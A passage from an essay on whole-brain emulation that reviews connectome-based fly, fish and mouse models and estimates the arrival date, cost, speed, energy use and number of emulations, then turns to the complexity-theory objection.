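Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input reaching it. Without input, v settles at −52. If v rises above −45, the neuron fires and v drops back to −52. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes g in each downstream neuron by 0.275 × n, where n is the number of synapses connecting the two. The change is positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones. In these equations, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses signal to it at once.

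Shiu's team tuned only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that switching on the fly's sugar sensors would activate the neuron that moves its proboscis, or feeding tube. They then used the model to predict which other neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on live flies confirmed most of the predictions. This is probably the best single result for the roadmap's hypothesis. The model ignores the shapes of neurons and has no hormones or learning, yet the wiring still carried enough information to pick out the right cells.

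### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating while dots representing its brain flickered alongside. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

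*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system worked. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The model ran for 15 milliseconds. The program then read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into commands such as "turn left" or "groom". Pretrained controllers from an existing model of the fly's body carried out the commands.

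A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, to turn such commands into leg movements. Eon's model included none of these neurons. A three-line script (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video, so nobody could tell from watching the fly whether the brain model was doing anything interesting.

Eon Systems was more careful in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and describes the visual activity in the video as "somewhat decorative". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company, said he had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another of Eon's advisers, reposted the comment. Andregg argued in defence that uploading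 comes in degrees, but on that view Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body.

Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to a fly's body through an artificial neural network. Although worms have no legs, the team was able to train the network until the body walked like a fly. Matching an animal's movements is therefore weak evidence of having matched its brain, at least when a trainable network connects the simulated brain to the body.

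The sphinx's makers suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, but a reviewer pointed out that they hadn't tried one. Other reviewers noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm network may have contributed a useful rhythm.

The same doubt applies to much recent work. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's connectome as the structure of a controller, but that controller was also trained. Later in 2026, after the release of a map of over 166,000 neurons from a male fly, hobbyists posted videos of the mapped network playing computer games. The maker of one demonstration told Mineault that it worked on a single music track and hardly used what the fly saw.

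### A fly with nothing trained

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated a fly using a newer connectome of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord. They kept all of Shiu's parameter values and trained nothing. One fixed rule converted smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another converted the network's output into walking and turning. They also ran the kind of control that the sphinx lacked, using a rewired fly in which each neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but had different partners.

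The flies then searched nine walled arenas containing 32 sources of odour.

| Version of the fly | Sources reached, average of 20 flies |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body (a centre for smell and learning) removed | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

The particular wiring matters a great deal, but it contributed less to the navigation than the table suggests. The fixed output rule works out which side the smell is coming from and multiplies the turn by the "valence", a number the brain supplies for how attractive the smell is. In a simpler arena with three sources, Minnick and colleagues held the valence at 1.44. The fly with no mushroom body then found all three every time, and the rewired fly averaged 2.55. Unlike the shuffled wiring, the measured wiring gets the valence right, but the steering comes from a rule that people wrote.

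Their tests outside the body don't depend on that rule. They took 15 pathways whose role in live flies was already known, wrote down in advance what would count as success, and stimulated each one. Seven passed outright. For instance, bitter tastes suppressed the feeding response to sugar, a result Minnick and colleagues had expected the model to get wrong. Its success with sugar itself is less impressive, since Shiu had tuned the model on that response. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of their target's input.

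In the simulation, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to activate the jump muscle's motor neuron, because gap junctions connect the two in a real fly and the map records only chemical synapses. The pathway worked when the team added a link by hand. Some steering neurons also had no effect, because they work by reducing leg activity on one side and the model's legs were inactive to begin with.

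The model's sense of smell was the least realistic. In a real fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells, which encode smells in the mushroom body, but in the model it activated 68%. This was partly because the software that inferred each neuron's chemical transmitter from the images had classed an important inhibitory cell as excitatory. Correcting that error reduced the activity, but not to a realistic level.

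### Fish and mice

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so microscopes can record activity in most of it. Several teams have imaged whole larval brains in enough detail to see synapses, but proofreading was still under way in 2025. Connectome-based models cover only parts of the brain.

Vishwanathan and colleagues modelled about 3,000 brainstem neurons, including the circuit that holds the eyes steady. They assumed that each neuron's output was proportional to its weighted inputs, and took the weights from synapse counts. The model correctly predicted how strongly each population of neurons responds to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. For a harder test, researchers have recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single larval fish for two hours and are mapping the same fish's wiring. They will then be able to check whether an animal's connectome predicts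 its own brain activity.

The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue, published by the MICrONS project in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The researchers had also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, which makes the data unusually valuable for learning how structure relates to function.

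The Allen Institute, which helped lead that work, describes a model of 230,000 neurons in a column of mouse visual cortex. Such models have no body, so researchers can compare them with recordings but not with a mouse's behavior. Researchers building larger mouse simulations have to guess at the wiring because nobody has mapped it.

### Networks as large as a human brain

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,012 graphics processors. The network ran at 1/120 of real time, so the five minutes of brain activity they simulated took about ten hours. They had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also cut the connections to about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

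Other large simulations have made similar compromises. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, cite a 2021 model of the human cerebellum that ran 600 times slower than real time. *CerebroSim* (2026) gives the size of a mouse simulation that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and modeled each neuron in much more detail.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
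|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sized cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | about 80 |
| Human-sized brain, Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | about 560 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | about 2,900 |

The *CerebroSim* simulator reached 100 trillion synapses on LineShine in September 2026. That is twice the Fudan figure and a tenth of the 10¹⁵ connections assumed in the roadmap for a spiking-network model.

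These runs are useful tests of hardware, but they provide little evidence about emulation because none of them copies anybody's brain. A human-sized network with guessed wiring matches a brain in size but captures almost none of the detail specific to a person. The largest map of human brain tissue at this resolution covers a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole brain. By 2025, people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

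### The rules behind learning

Most of the models above calculate how signals pass through a network over milliseconds or seconds, but their synapses stay fixed. In a living brain, activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and over longer periods connections grow or disappear. As the roadmap warned, an emulated lawyer with fixed synapses would form no new memories. Even Sotala's restarted worker has to remember the morning's instructions in the afternoon.

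Better microscopes won't solve this on their own, because an image of a synapse may reveal how strong it was when the animal died, but not how much it would have changed after another day's experience. To find that out, researchers have to follow living synapses over time. Whole-brain recordings usually last minutes or hours, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the longest in any species cover no more than about a hundredth of a lifetime.

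Minnick and colleagues added some learning to their simulated fly. Neuroscientists already knew that flies learn to avoid a smell when dopamine, released during punishment, weakens certain synapses leading out of the Kenyon cells. The team wrote that rule into the model and paired an odour with a simulated punishment signal six times. All 20 flies reached the source of the odour before training, and none did afterwards.

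However, the simulated flies avoided the odour just as much when they were punished without it. So many Kenyon cells were firing all the time that the rule could not single out the ones that mattered. The flies learned properly only after the team reduced one class of synapses to 15% of the strength implied by the map. The model needed this correction, based on measurements from real flies, even though people already knew where the learning happens, its direction and the chemical that triggers it. Nobody knows this much about most of the human cortex.

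Insects may also be an easy case. Mineault notes that wiring is similar from one fly to the next and accounts for much of what flies do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning. A model that leaves out learning would therefore miss a few of a fly's habits, but most of a lawyer's professional skills.

### Does the wiring settle the function?

Neuroscientists often object that the same connectome can produce many patterns of activity, depending on properties the connectome doesn't record. Mineault lists some of them, including the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Recording the brain's activity helps, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that different sets of values can often reproduce the same recording. They want more experiments that switch individual neurons on or off and measure what changes elsewhere.

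The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum uses this to argue against the whole project in *Everything and More* (2022). He says emulation is attractive because it would copy a mind without anyone having to understand it. But a connectome leaves out hormones such as testosterone and neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, which can change how a neuron fires or silence an entire circuit. A drug can put someone to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without altering a single connection. If details like these matter to the mind, engineers have to copy the brain at a finer level, which requires much more data and more of the understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

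His facts are right, and the worm experiments support him. But the roadmap never claimed that a connectome would be enough, and it allowed for neuromodulators. Serotonin is important, but a model doesn't have to follow every serotonin molecule if scale separation holds at the level of concentrations. Expansion microscopy preserves proteins that electron microscopy misses, so future maps should contain some of the missing chemistry.

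Mandelbaum also argues that emulations might lack motivation. If consciousness depends on the brain's specific biology, and wanting something requires feeling a certain way, then emulations would want nothing. He concludes that they would be "giant calculators" in that case, and that getting them to do anything would take another conceptual breakthrough.

This would matter for the economy if it were true, but it confuses missing feelings with missing physical parts. An emulated lawyer may well sit and do nothing if the model leaves out the dopamine system, but that is an engineering fault that better data could fix. If the model includes everything physical, the lawyer will pick up the phone with or without feelings, just as the emulated chemist would do the same chemistry either way.

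Mandelbaum's doubt that whole-brain emulation can be achieved without new science is better founded. Researchers will probably never record every neuron in a human brain, so they will have to infer what each one does from its shape, connections and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. They plan to learn the relationship in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then apply it to larger brains. Learning that relationship would go beyond copying, though it would not amount to a theory of how thought works.

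### From flies to people

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* says the main barrier to better models is a lack of experimental data, rather than computers or algorithms. It estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for a fly or a larval zebrafish.

A failed attempt to emulate a fly would be more informative than a successful one. If a team had a fly's complete wiring, its chemistry and good recordings, and the model still couldn't behave like a fly, the case for emulating people would look very weak. Success would show that at least an insect brain can have the scale separation that the roadmap assumed. It would not show whether the same level of detail is enough for human cortex, or whether anyone could find the update rules that let a person learn a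 new job.

Nobody would have a full recording of the original brain to check a human emulation against, so the decisive tests would have to be behavioural. Behaviour could be stronger evidence here than it was for the digital sphinx, because somebody's past is much harder to train into a model than walking is. An examiner could ask the emulated lawyer about a case that only the original had worked on and that appeared nowhere in the builders' data. The examiner could then teach her an unfamiliar area of law and test her on it a month later.

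## Estimates of arrival, number, speed and cost

One working emulation would be a great scientific achievement but would barely change the economy. The argument from numbers depends on there being millions of them, each costing less to run than a person costs to hire. Whether that is possible depends on how much computing an emulation needs and how cheap computing is when the first one works. Researchers have estimated both, along with the date of the first emulation, and much of what they found can be checked with simple arithmetic.

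### When it might arrive

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the roadmap's single dates with a spread of probabilities. A Monte Carlo model picks random values for everything uncertain, works out the result, and does this many times over. Sandberg ran his 100,000 times. Each run goes like this:

1. The program picks a level of detail from the roadmap's scale, centred on detailed electrophysiology and usually within a level of it. This fixes how much computing power the emulation needs.
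2. It picks a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. It draws a possible future for the price of computing, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data. The curve climbs exponentially and then flattens, to allow for physical limits. Hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough of it to run one emulation in real time.
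4. It picks a year in the three decades after 2014 for serious research on brain-scale scanning to begin. Scanning succeeds about ten years later, give or take ten.
5. Neuroscientists start in the same year and learn to turn scans into working models. Sandberg thought this the hardest step to predict and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready, so the arrival date is max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

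Among the model runs that succeed, half have an emulation by 2064. A quarter have one by 2053 and three quarters by 2080, while only 2.4% have one before 2040. The 2064 date comes from this model, not the 2008 roadmap. In 20% of all runs, emulation never arrives because computers stop improving before they are good enough. When those runs are included, the median arrival date moves to around 2070.

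Sandberg also tried an older dataset by the economist William Nordhaus, and a plain exponential curve that never flattens.

| Hardware data | Median arrival | Middle half of runs | Runs that never succeed | Technology most often last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-curve | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware (56%) |
| Nordhaus, S-curve | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Plain exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None, given long enough | Hardware |

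The dates cover only successful runs. Sandberg writes that the alternatives don't change his conclusions drastically, but this is hard to reconcile with the table. The exponential curve delays emulation by half a century because it follows the slow long-run trend in computing and doesn't reflect the faster progress after 2000. With Nordhaus's data, emulation arrives five years earlier in the typical successful run, but most runs fail, so the median over all runs is "never".

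The supercomputers built since then fit the S-curves better than the exponential. Between Roadrunner and El Capitan, computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 6.5 years. At that rate, a mid-range budget of $32 million would buy the roadmap's 10²² FLOP/s in about 2057, so 2115 looks too late for the hardware.

The research start date has held up less well. Twelve of Sandberg's thirty years have passed, and nobody has begun scanning at near the scale of a human brain. In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons describes an American government programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. If serious work on human brains has not yet begun, the average start date moves from 2029 to 2035.

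Sandberg said that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since most of the inputs were his own guesses. He also assumed that neuroscientists can learn to interpret the scans, given time, so the 20% failure rate covers only the chance that computers don't become powerful enough.

### The hardware surplus

The more useful part of the model is Sandberg's estimate of how many emulations $1 million of hardware could run on the day emulation first works. He calls this number the overshoot. He chose $1 million as roughly the price at which an emulation starts to compete with a person. That seems about right, since a $1 million computer that lasts four years costs $29 an hour before electricity.

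If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation will run on a computer that someone has only just become able to afford. That computer will cost between $1 million and $1 billion, so $1 million will buy between a thousandth and all of the computing power needed for one emulation. The number of emulations can then grow only as fast as people buy computers and prices fall.

The roadmap pointed out that if neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, powerful computers will already be in place when the first emulation works. Sandberg's results for this surplus of computing power are densest below 1,000 emulations per million dollars, but the upper quarter reaches several billion and the upper tenth reaches 10¹⁶.

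The hardware surplus largely determines whether the change would be gradual or sudden. If the first emulation needs a $1 billion computer, a company with $10 billion to spend could run ten. With a surplus of 1,000, it could run ten million. The owners could also use some of the spare hardware to run fewer emulations faster, as far as the brain's structure allows.

Technologies rarely jump like this, but a comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, explains why emulation might. Most inventors build up a technology piece by piece, whereas the builders of an emulation would copy a finished design. The comment compares this to picking the lock on a store of alien machinery, where slow progress yields nothing until the door opens.

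When a $1 billion computer can first run an emulation, the surplus is 0.001. If it grows tenfold every 6.5 years, it reaches one after about 20 years, 1,000 after 39 and a billion after 78. The surpluses in the billions therefore require a very long delay in neuroscience, much faster progress in hardware, or a brain far simpler than the roadmap expected.

Some of Sandberg's hardware projections are faster than physics permits. His 90% range for computing in 2100 runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar. He also cites a physical limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a kilogram of ordinary matter. At the top of his range, one dollar would have to buy three trillion kilograms of computer running at that limit. Sandberg doubted how much weight the extreme surpluses deserve, and projections like this are a good reason to give them very little, but a surplus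 in the thousands does not require such extreme hardware.

### What one emulation would cost now

Nobody can run a human emulation today, but its hardware needs are known well enough to estimate a price. Writing in Asimov Press, Schons estimates that a human-scale simulation with simple neurons would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit for counting AI hardware, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the model would take between 12,500 and 37,500 H100s. Schons's own figure is 20,000.

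Memory bandwidth, more than processing speed, determines how many chips an emulation would need. An H100 reaches its advertised speed with circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, which are poorly suited to the brain's sparse, irregular connections. On the chip's ordinary circuits, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need about 150,000 chips. A simple program that updates each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, at 16 bytes per synapse, would have to read 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second, which would use the full memory bandwidth of nine million H100s.

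Nearly all of that work is wasted, because most neurons fire only a few times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating what has changed since the last one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cuts the computing needed by a couple of orders of magnitude, though they warn that detailed neuron models are hard to adapt and that tracking the events adds overhead. The program still has to store every synapse, so the machine would still need many chips, mainly for their memory.

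Renting 20,000 H100s at about $2 per chip per hour costs $40,000 an hour, or $1.4 billion over four years. In Sandberg's terms, the surplus today would be about 0.0007, just below his range for the case where hardware comes last. Hanson guessed that the first copy of an emulation might cost millions, which is far too low for current hardware.

Even this may be optimistic. The scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues priced leave out the long-term changes in synapses that learning requires. If recording those changes doubled the storage for each synapse, the number of chips would double too. Programmers might reduce the storage by using less precise numbers or deleting the weakest synapses, but nobody knows whether an emulated person would survive the deletions. If an emulation needs the roadmap's 10²² FLOP/s, the cost could be up to a thousand times higher, and it would take about another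 20 years of progress to offset the increase.

### How fast it could think

The brain model has to advance in small steps, typically 100 microseconds of brain time each. To run in real time, all the chips must finish each step and pass on their spikes within 100 microseconds. At ten times real time they have 10 microseconds, and at a hundred times they have 1 microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to cross a data centre's network and come back.

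With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. A fairly detailed neuron needs about 350 operations per step, so each step takes the chip 1.5 billion operations. At 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the practical 16-bit speed of an H100's ordinary circuits, that takes around 11 microseconds, which is already too slow for ten times real time. Allowing for the synapses and for messages between chips, a reasonable upper limit is about five times real time.

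This limit applies to one design, and engineers can get round parts of it. Spreading the neurons over more chips would shorten each step, at a higher price. The chips may also not need to exchange spikes at every step, because a spike takes time to travel. The delay in Shiu's fly model was 1.8 milliseconds, or 18 steps, so chips that hold distant parts of the brain could save up their spikes and send them less often. About a hundred times real time may therefore be possible one day on better hardware. A thousand times would be harder, because each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. Light in an optical fibre covers only about 20 metres in that time, so a computer that had to exchange signals at every step would need to fit in a large room.

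Experiments so far are nowhere near these estimates. The human-sized network at Fudan University ran 120 times slower than real time. Asimov Press attributes the delay mainly to communication, because processors sat idle while waiting for data from neighbouring processors. Running at five times real time would require a 600-fold speedup, and the model would also have to be more realistic.

### How many, and when at a human wage

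Epoch AI recently counted the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s in the largest known AI data centres. If those sites did nothing else, they could run about 790 emulations at 20,000 chips each, or between about 420 and 1,260 over the range of memory estimates. Smaller and unlisted sites would add to the total. Even a world total of 40 million chips would support only a few thousand emulations, and a million emulations would need 20 billion H100s.

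So if people learned tomorrow how to emulate human minds, they would gain, at enormous expense, about as many workers as a mid-sized company employs, which is too few to be a new labour force. Several thousand copies of the best living chemist, each running five times faster than the original, could still matter a great deal to chemistry.

Costs will fall, though. If a skilled professional costs $200 an hour, the cost of an emulation would have to fall 200-fold from $40,000 an hour to match. At a tenfold reduction every 6.5 years, this would take 15 years, until about 2041. An emulation that ran five times faster on the same chips would cost $8,000 per hour of work and reach $200 in about ten years.

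That trend measures processing power per dollar, but an emulation depends more on memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report how much more slowly memory and the links between chips have improved. Their figures measure performance, not price, so the years below are only a guide to what happens if memory or the links between chips turn out to be the limit.

| What limits the emulation | Past improvement | Years for a 200-fold gain |
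|---|---|---|
| Processing per dollar, supercomputers | Tenfold in 6.5 years | 15 |
| Memory capacity, supercomputers | 540-fold in 20 years | 17 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6-fold in 2 years | 23 |
| Links between chips | 1.4-fold in 2 years | 31 |

On these figures, a simple emulation could compete with a professional on price sometime between the early 2040s and the late 2050s. Other kinds of AI may do the same work for less by then, so it is unclear whether anybody would hire an emulation.

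### Energy

Running an emulation would also take a lot of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts before cooling, while a human brain uses about 20 watts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $1,400 an hour, seven times the professional's wage, so an emulation would be unaffordable today even if the chips were free. A million emulations on such chips would use about four times as much electricity as the world does now.

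Sandberg added energy to his model and got similar results. In most runs, the first emulations use far more power than a living brain, and in some runs a single emulation needs more power than the world generated in 2010. He expected power use to be a constraint if hardware is the last requirement to be met. If neuroscience is last, computers will have had decades to become more efficient, and the emulations may need very little power.

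That improvement can't go on forever with ordinary computers. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Sandberg's trends start to run into this limit, called Landauer's limit, after about 2050. Cooling a computer from room temperature to 3 degrees above absolute zero would lower the limit only a hundredfold, and the refrigeration takes energy. To improve further, engineers would need reversible computers, which avoid erasing information.

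### A mind on every phone

*Complexity no Bar to AI* presents a hypothetical in which there are millions or billions of human-level minds. Billions of emulations would mean about one for every smartphone in the world, which raises the question of whether an emulation could ever run on something like a phone.

Phones have far too little memory to hold an emulation of a human brain. At one byte per synapse, far less than the models above use, the brain would take up 170 terabytes. That is around a hundred times the storage of the largest-capacity phones, and about 17,000 times the working memory of a phone with 10 gigabytes. If phone memory grew as fast as supercomputer memory has, closing the gap in working memory would take about 31 years. Power is the harder problem. A phone can run at perhaps five watts without overheating, a quarter of what the brain uses, so it would have to be several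 times more efficient than the brain while tracking every synapse.

A human-level mind of some other design could still fit on a phone. It wouldn't have to store anyone's synapses, but it wouldn't be an emulation. There could be billions of emulations only after computers become more efficient than biology, and no trend measured so far supports a forecast of that many. Millions are more plausible, given several decades and a great many power stations.

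### The price of the first scan

In an article for Asimov Press, Schons estimates that the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Both estimates depend on researchers first emulating the brain of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fly. He calls the estimates optimistic and says costs could easily be ten times higher, with delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human.

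His budget of tens of billions of dollars for the whole human project looks tight by his own figures. Scaling up from the mouse, he estimates that the wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion for the first human brain and tens of billions for each one after that, at today's equipment prices. The budget therefore depends on scanning becoming much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues say that imaging one human brain within a decade using electron microscopes would take about 30,000 machines working in parallel.

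These costs would shape who gets emulated. If each new scan costs billions and each copy costs only the hardware it runs on, the owners will scan a few people and copy them many times. Sandberg's model supports the same conclusion for cases where scanning is the last problem to be solved. A million workers could be copies of about a dozen people.

The first emulations may not be copies of particular people. Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains to fill the gaps, so the result would be a generic human without any one person's memories. That would weaken the economic argument more than he suggests. Hanson's lawyer is valuable because she can practise law on her first day. A generic emulation would have to learn law first, which it could do only if its builders had solved the problem of long-term learning.

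Schons thinks AI systems will speed up parts of this work, but that much of it consists of handling tissue. How long that takes depends on chemical processes, such as a chemical soaking through a brain, which better software can't make faster.

If his date is right, the surplus would be modest. On the supercomputer trend, the number of emulations per million dollars would rise from 0.0007 today to between one and two in 2048. The first emulation would then arrive about when emulations become as cheap as people, so there would be neither a long wait for prices to fall nor a vast stock of idle hardware. A delay until 2064 would raise the surplus to around 500.

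### What researchers expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) is the largest survey to ask neuroscientists directly. It received 312 responses from two groups: researchers who study how the brain stores memories (12% responded) and people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference (7%). The invitation mentioned only memory, which should have kept emulation enthusiasts from being overrepresented.

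In one survey question, respondents estimated "by which year there will have existed a whole brain emulation" of a worm, a mouse and a human. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that the two behave indistinguishably. Each respondent gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that such an emulation would have existed.

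| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are medians. The human date is about 60 years later than Sandberg's and more than 75 years later than Schons's. Some of the gap may come from the question, since an emulation can be good enough for a job long before its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. The answer options were also far apart, going from 2095 to 2125 to 2150. But the neuroscientists didn't expect even a worm emulation until 2045, which suggests they take the problem of turning wiring into function more seriously than the modellers do.

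The respondents were also unsure whether emulation can be done at all. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce the original's long-term memories, assuming a perfectly preserved brain and detailed recordings from other members of the species. The figure rose to 62% with recordings from the same animal. The 40% estimate is the relevant one for people, because nobody expects to record every neuron in a living human brain. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons doubts that whole-brain recordings at this level will be possible even in mice before late this century.

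Sandberg's model leaves out this doubt about whether scans contain enough information. If there is a 40% chance that they do, and an 80% chance that computers become good enough, the chance of ever emulating a particular person is about a third. Yet the same neuroscientists gave even odds of a human emulation by 2125. They may have had a looser standard in mind for that question, or may not have compared their answers.

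Surveys of AI researchers provide less evidence about when emulation might arrive. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to machines that can do most human jobs. About 550 people were asked and 170 replied, choosing as many approaches as they liked. Overall, 29% chose whole-brain emulation. The share was 46% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and zero among the 29 respondents from the hundred most-cited AI researchers. The conferences were held in Oxford and hosted by Müller and Bostrom's institute, so the people who attended are not a fair sample of the field.

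Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields about computers with subjective experience. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first computers with subjective experience to be machine-learning systems. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already take the subject seriously.

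Experts' predicted dates deserve limited trust. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report that the wording of a question can move forecasts about AI by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Experts have also been wrong about the brain. In a poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, reprinted by Müller and Bostrom, 12 of 110 people expected that within ten years scientists would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, while 15 said "never".

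## The objection from computational complexity

Computers may one day be cheap enough to run millions of emulations, but some critics doubt that millions of minds would achieve much more than thousands. They argue from complexity theory that the difficulty of the problems most worth solving grows much faster than their size, so a huge increase in thinking power would produce only a small increase in results.

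Naam's main example is computational chemistry. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he writes that it is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the field began in the 1950s. An exact answer requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which nobody attempts for more than a few electrons. The fastest approximations are the least accurate, and even their running time grows with the square of the system's size.

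Chess programs show a similar pattern. A 2018 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, charts more than thirty years of their progress. Computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially, while the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, rose in nearly a straight line. The post suggests that designing intelligent machines may be similar. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, after time T it reaches only about T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

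The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues more generally in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. An online *Summary* of his paper adds Go, protein folding and weather prediction as fields where exponential growth in computing power produced linear gains. It also cites the 33-million-fold growth in the number of transistors on a chip over 50 years. If intelligence had kept pace with hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

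These critics had self-improving AI in mind, and a new kind of AI might at least bring better methods. An emulation brings only the methods its original already had, so it has no other advantage if extra copies and extra speed help little.

### What a millionfold increase buys

If a million emulations split a single problem without waste, how much they gain depends on how fast its difficulty grows.

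| Steps needed at size n | Largest problem they can now solve |
|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 times larger |
| n² | 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | 100 times larger |
| n⁷ | about 7 times larger |
| 1.1ⁿ | 145 units larger |
| 2ⁿ | 20 units larger |

The last row illustrates the critics' case. For a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, each doubling of effort increases the solvable size by only one unit, and as *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* observes, a user can double computing power only so many times before running out of money. But the arithmetic in the second row is equally valid, and the thousandfold gain it shows is hard to call small.

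The table also assumes that everybody is working on the same problem, which is unusual. A million emulated contract lawyers would mostly write separate contracts, each no longer or harder than today's. Their output would be a million times one lawyer's, whatever the complexity class, because no single problem has grown. So the objection applies much more strongly to research on a few very hard problems than to ordinary professional work.

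Emulations would also be an inefficient way to search through possibilities. On Schons's estimate, one emulation needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A person takes several seconds to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers, while the same hardware, used directly, could do roughly 10¹⁹ multiplications every second. For a plain 2ⁿ search, an ordinary program would be a much better use of that hardware. Emulated people would be useful for work that nobody knows how to program, such as choosing a promising question or noticing that a seemingly hard problem is easy. Complexity theory has no formula for how fast that kind of work gets harder.

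### Naam's model of shrinking gains

Naam's argument gets more precise when he turns to minds that design better minds. Call the intelligence of the whole team that builds the first AI 1, and suppose that the AI comes out at 2. If designing a mind of intelligence J has difficulty Jᵖ, the team has managed a task of difficulty 2ᵖ. A mind of intelligence I does I times as much design work as the team, so it can manage I × 2ᵖ. Setting Jᵖ equal to that and taking the p-th root gives the intelligence of the next generation:

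I(next) = 2 × I^(1/p)

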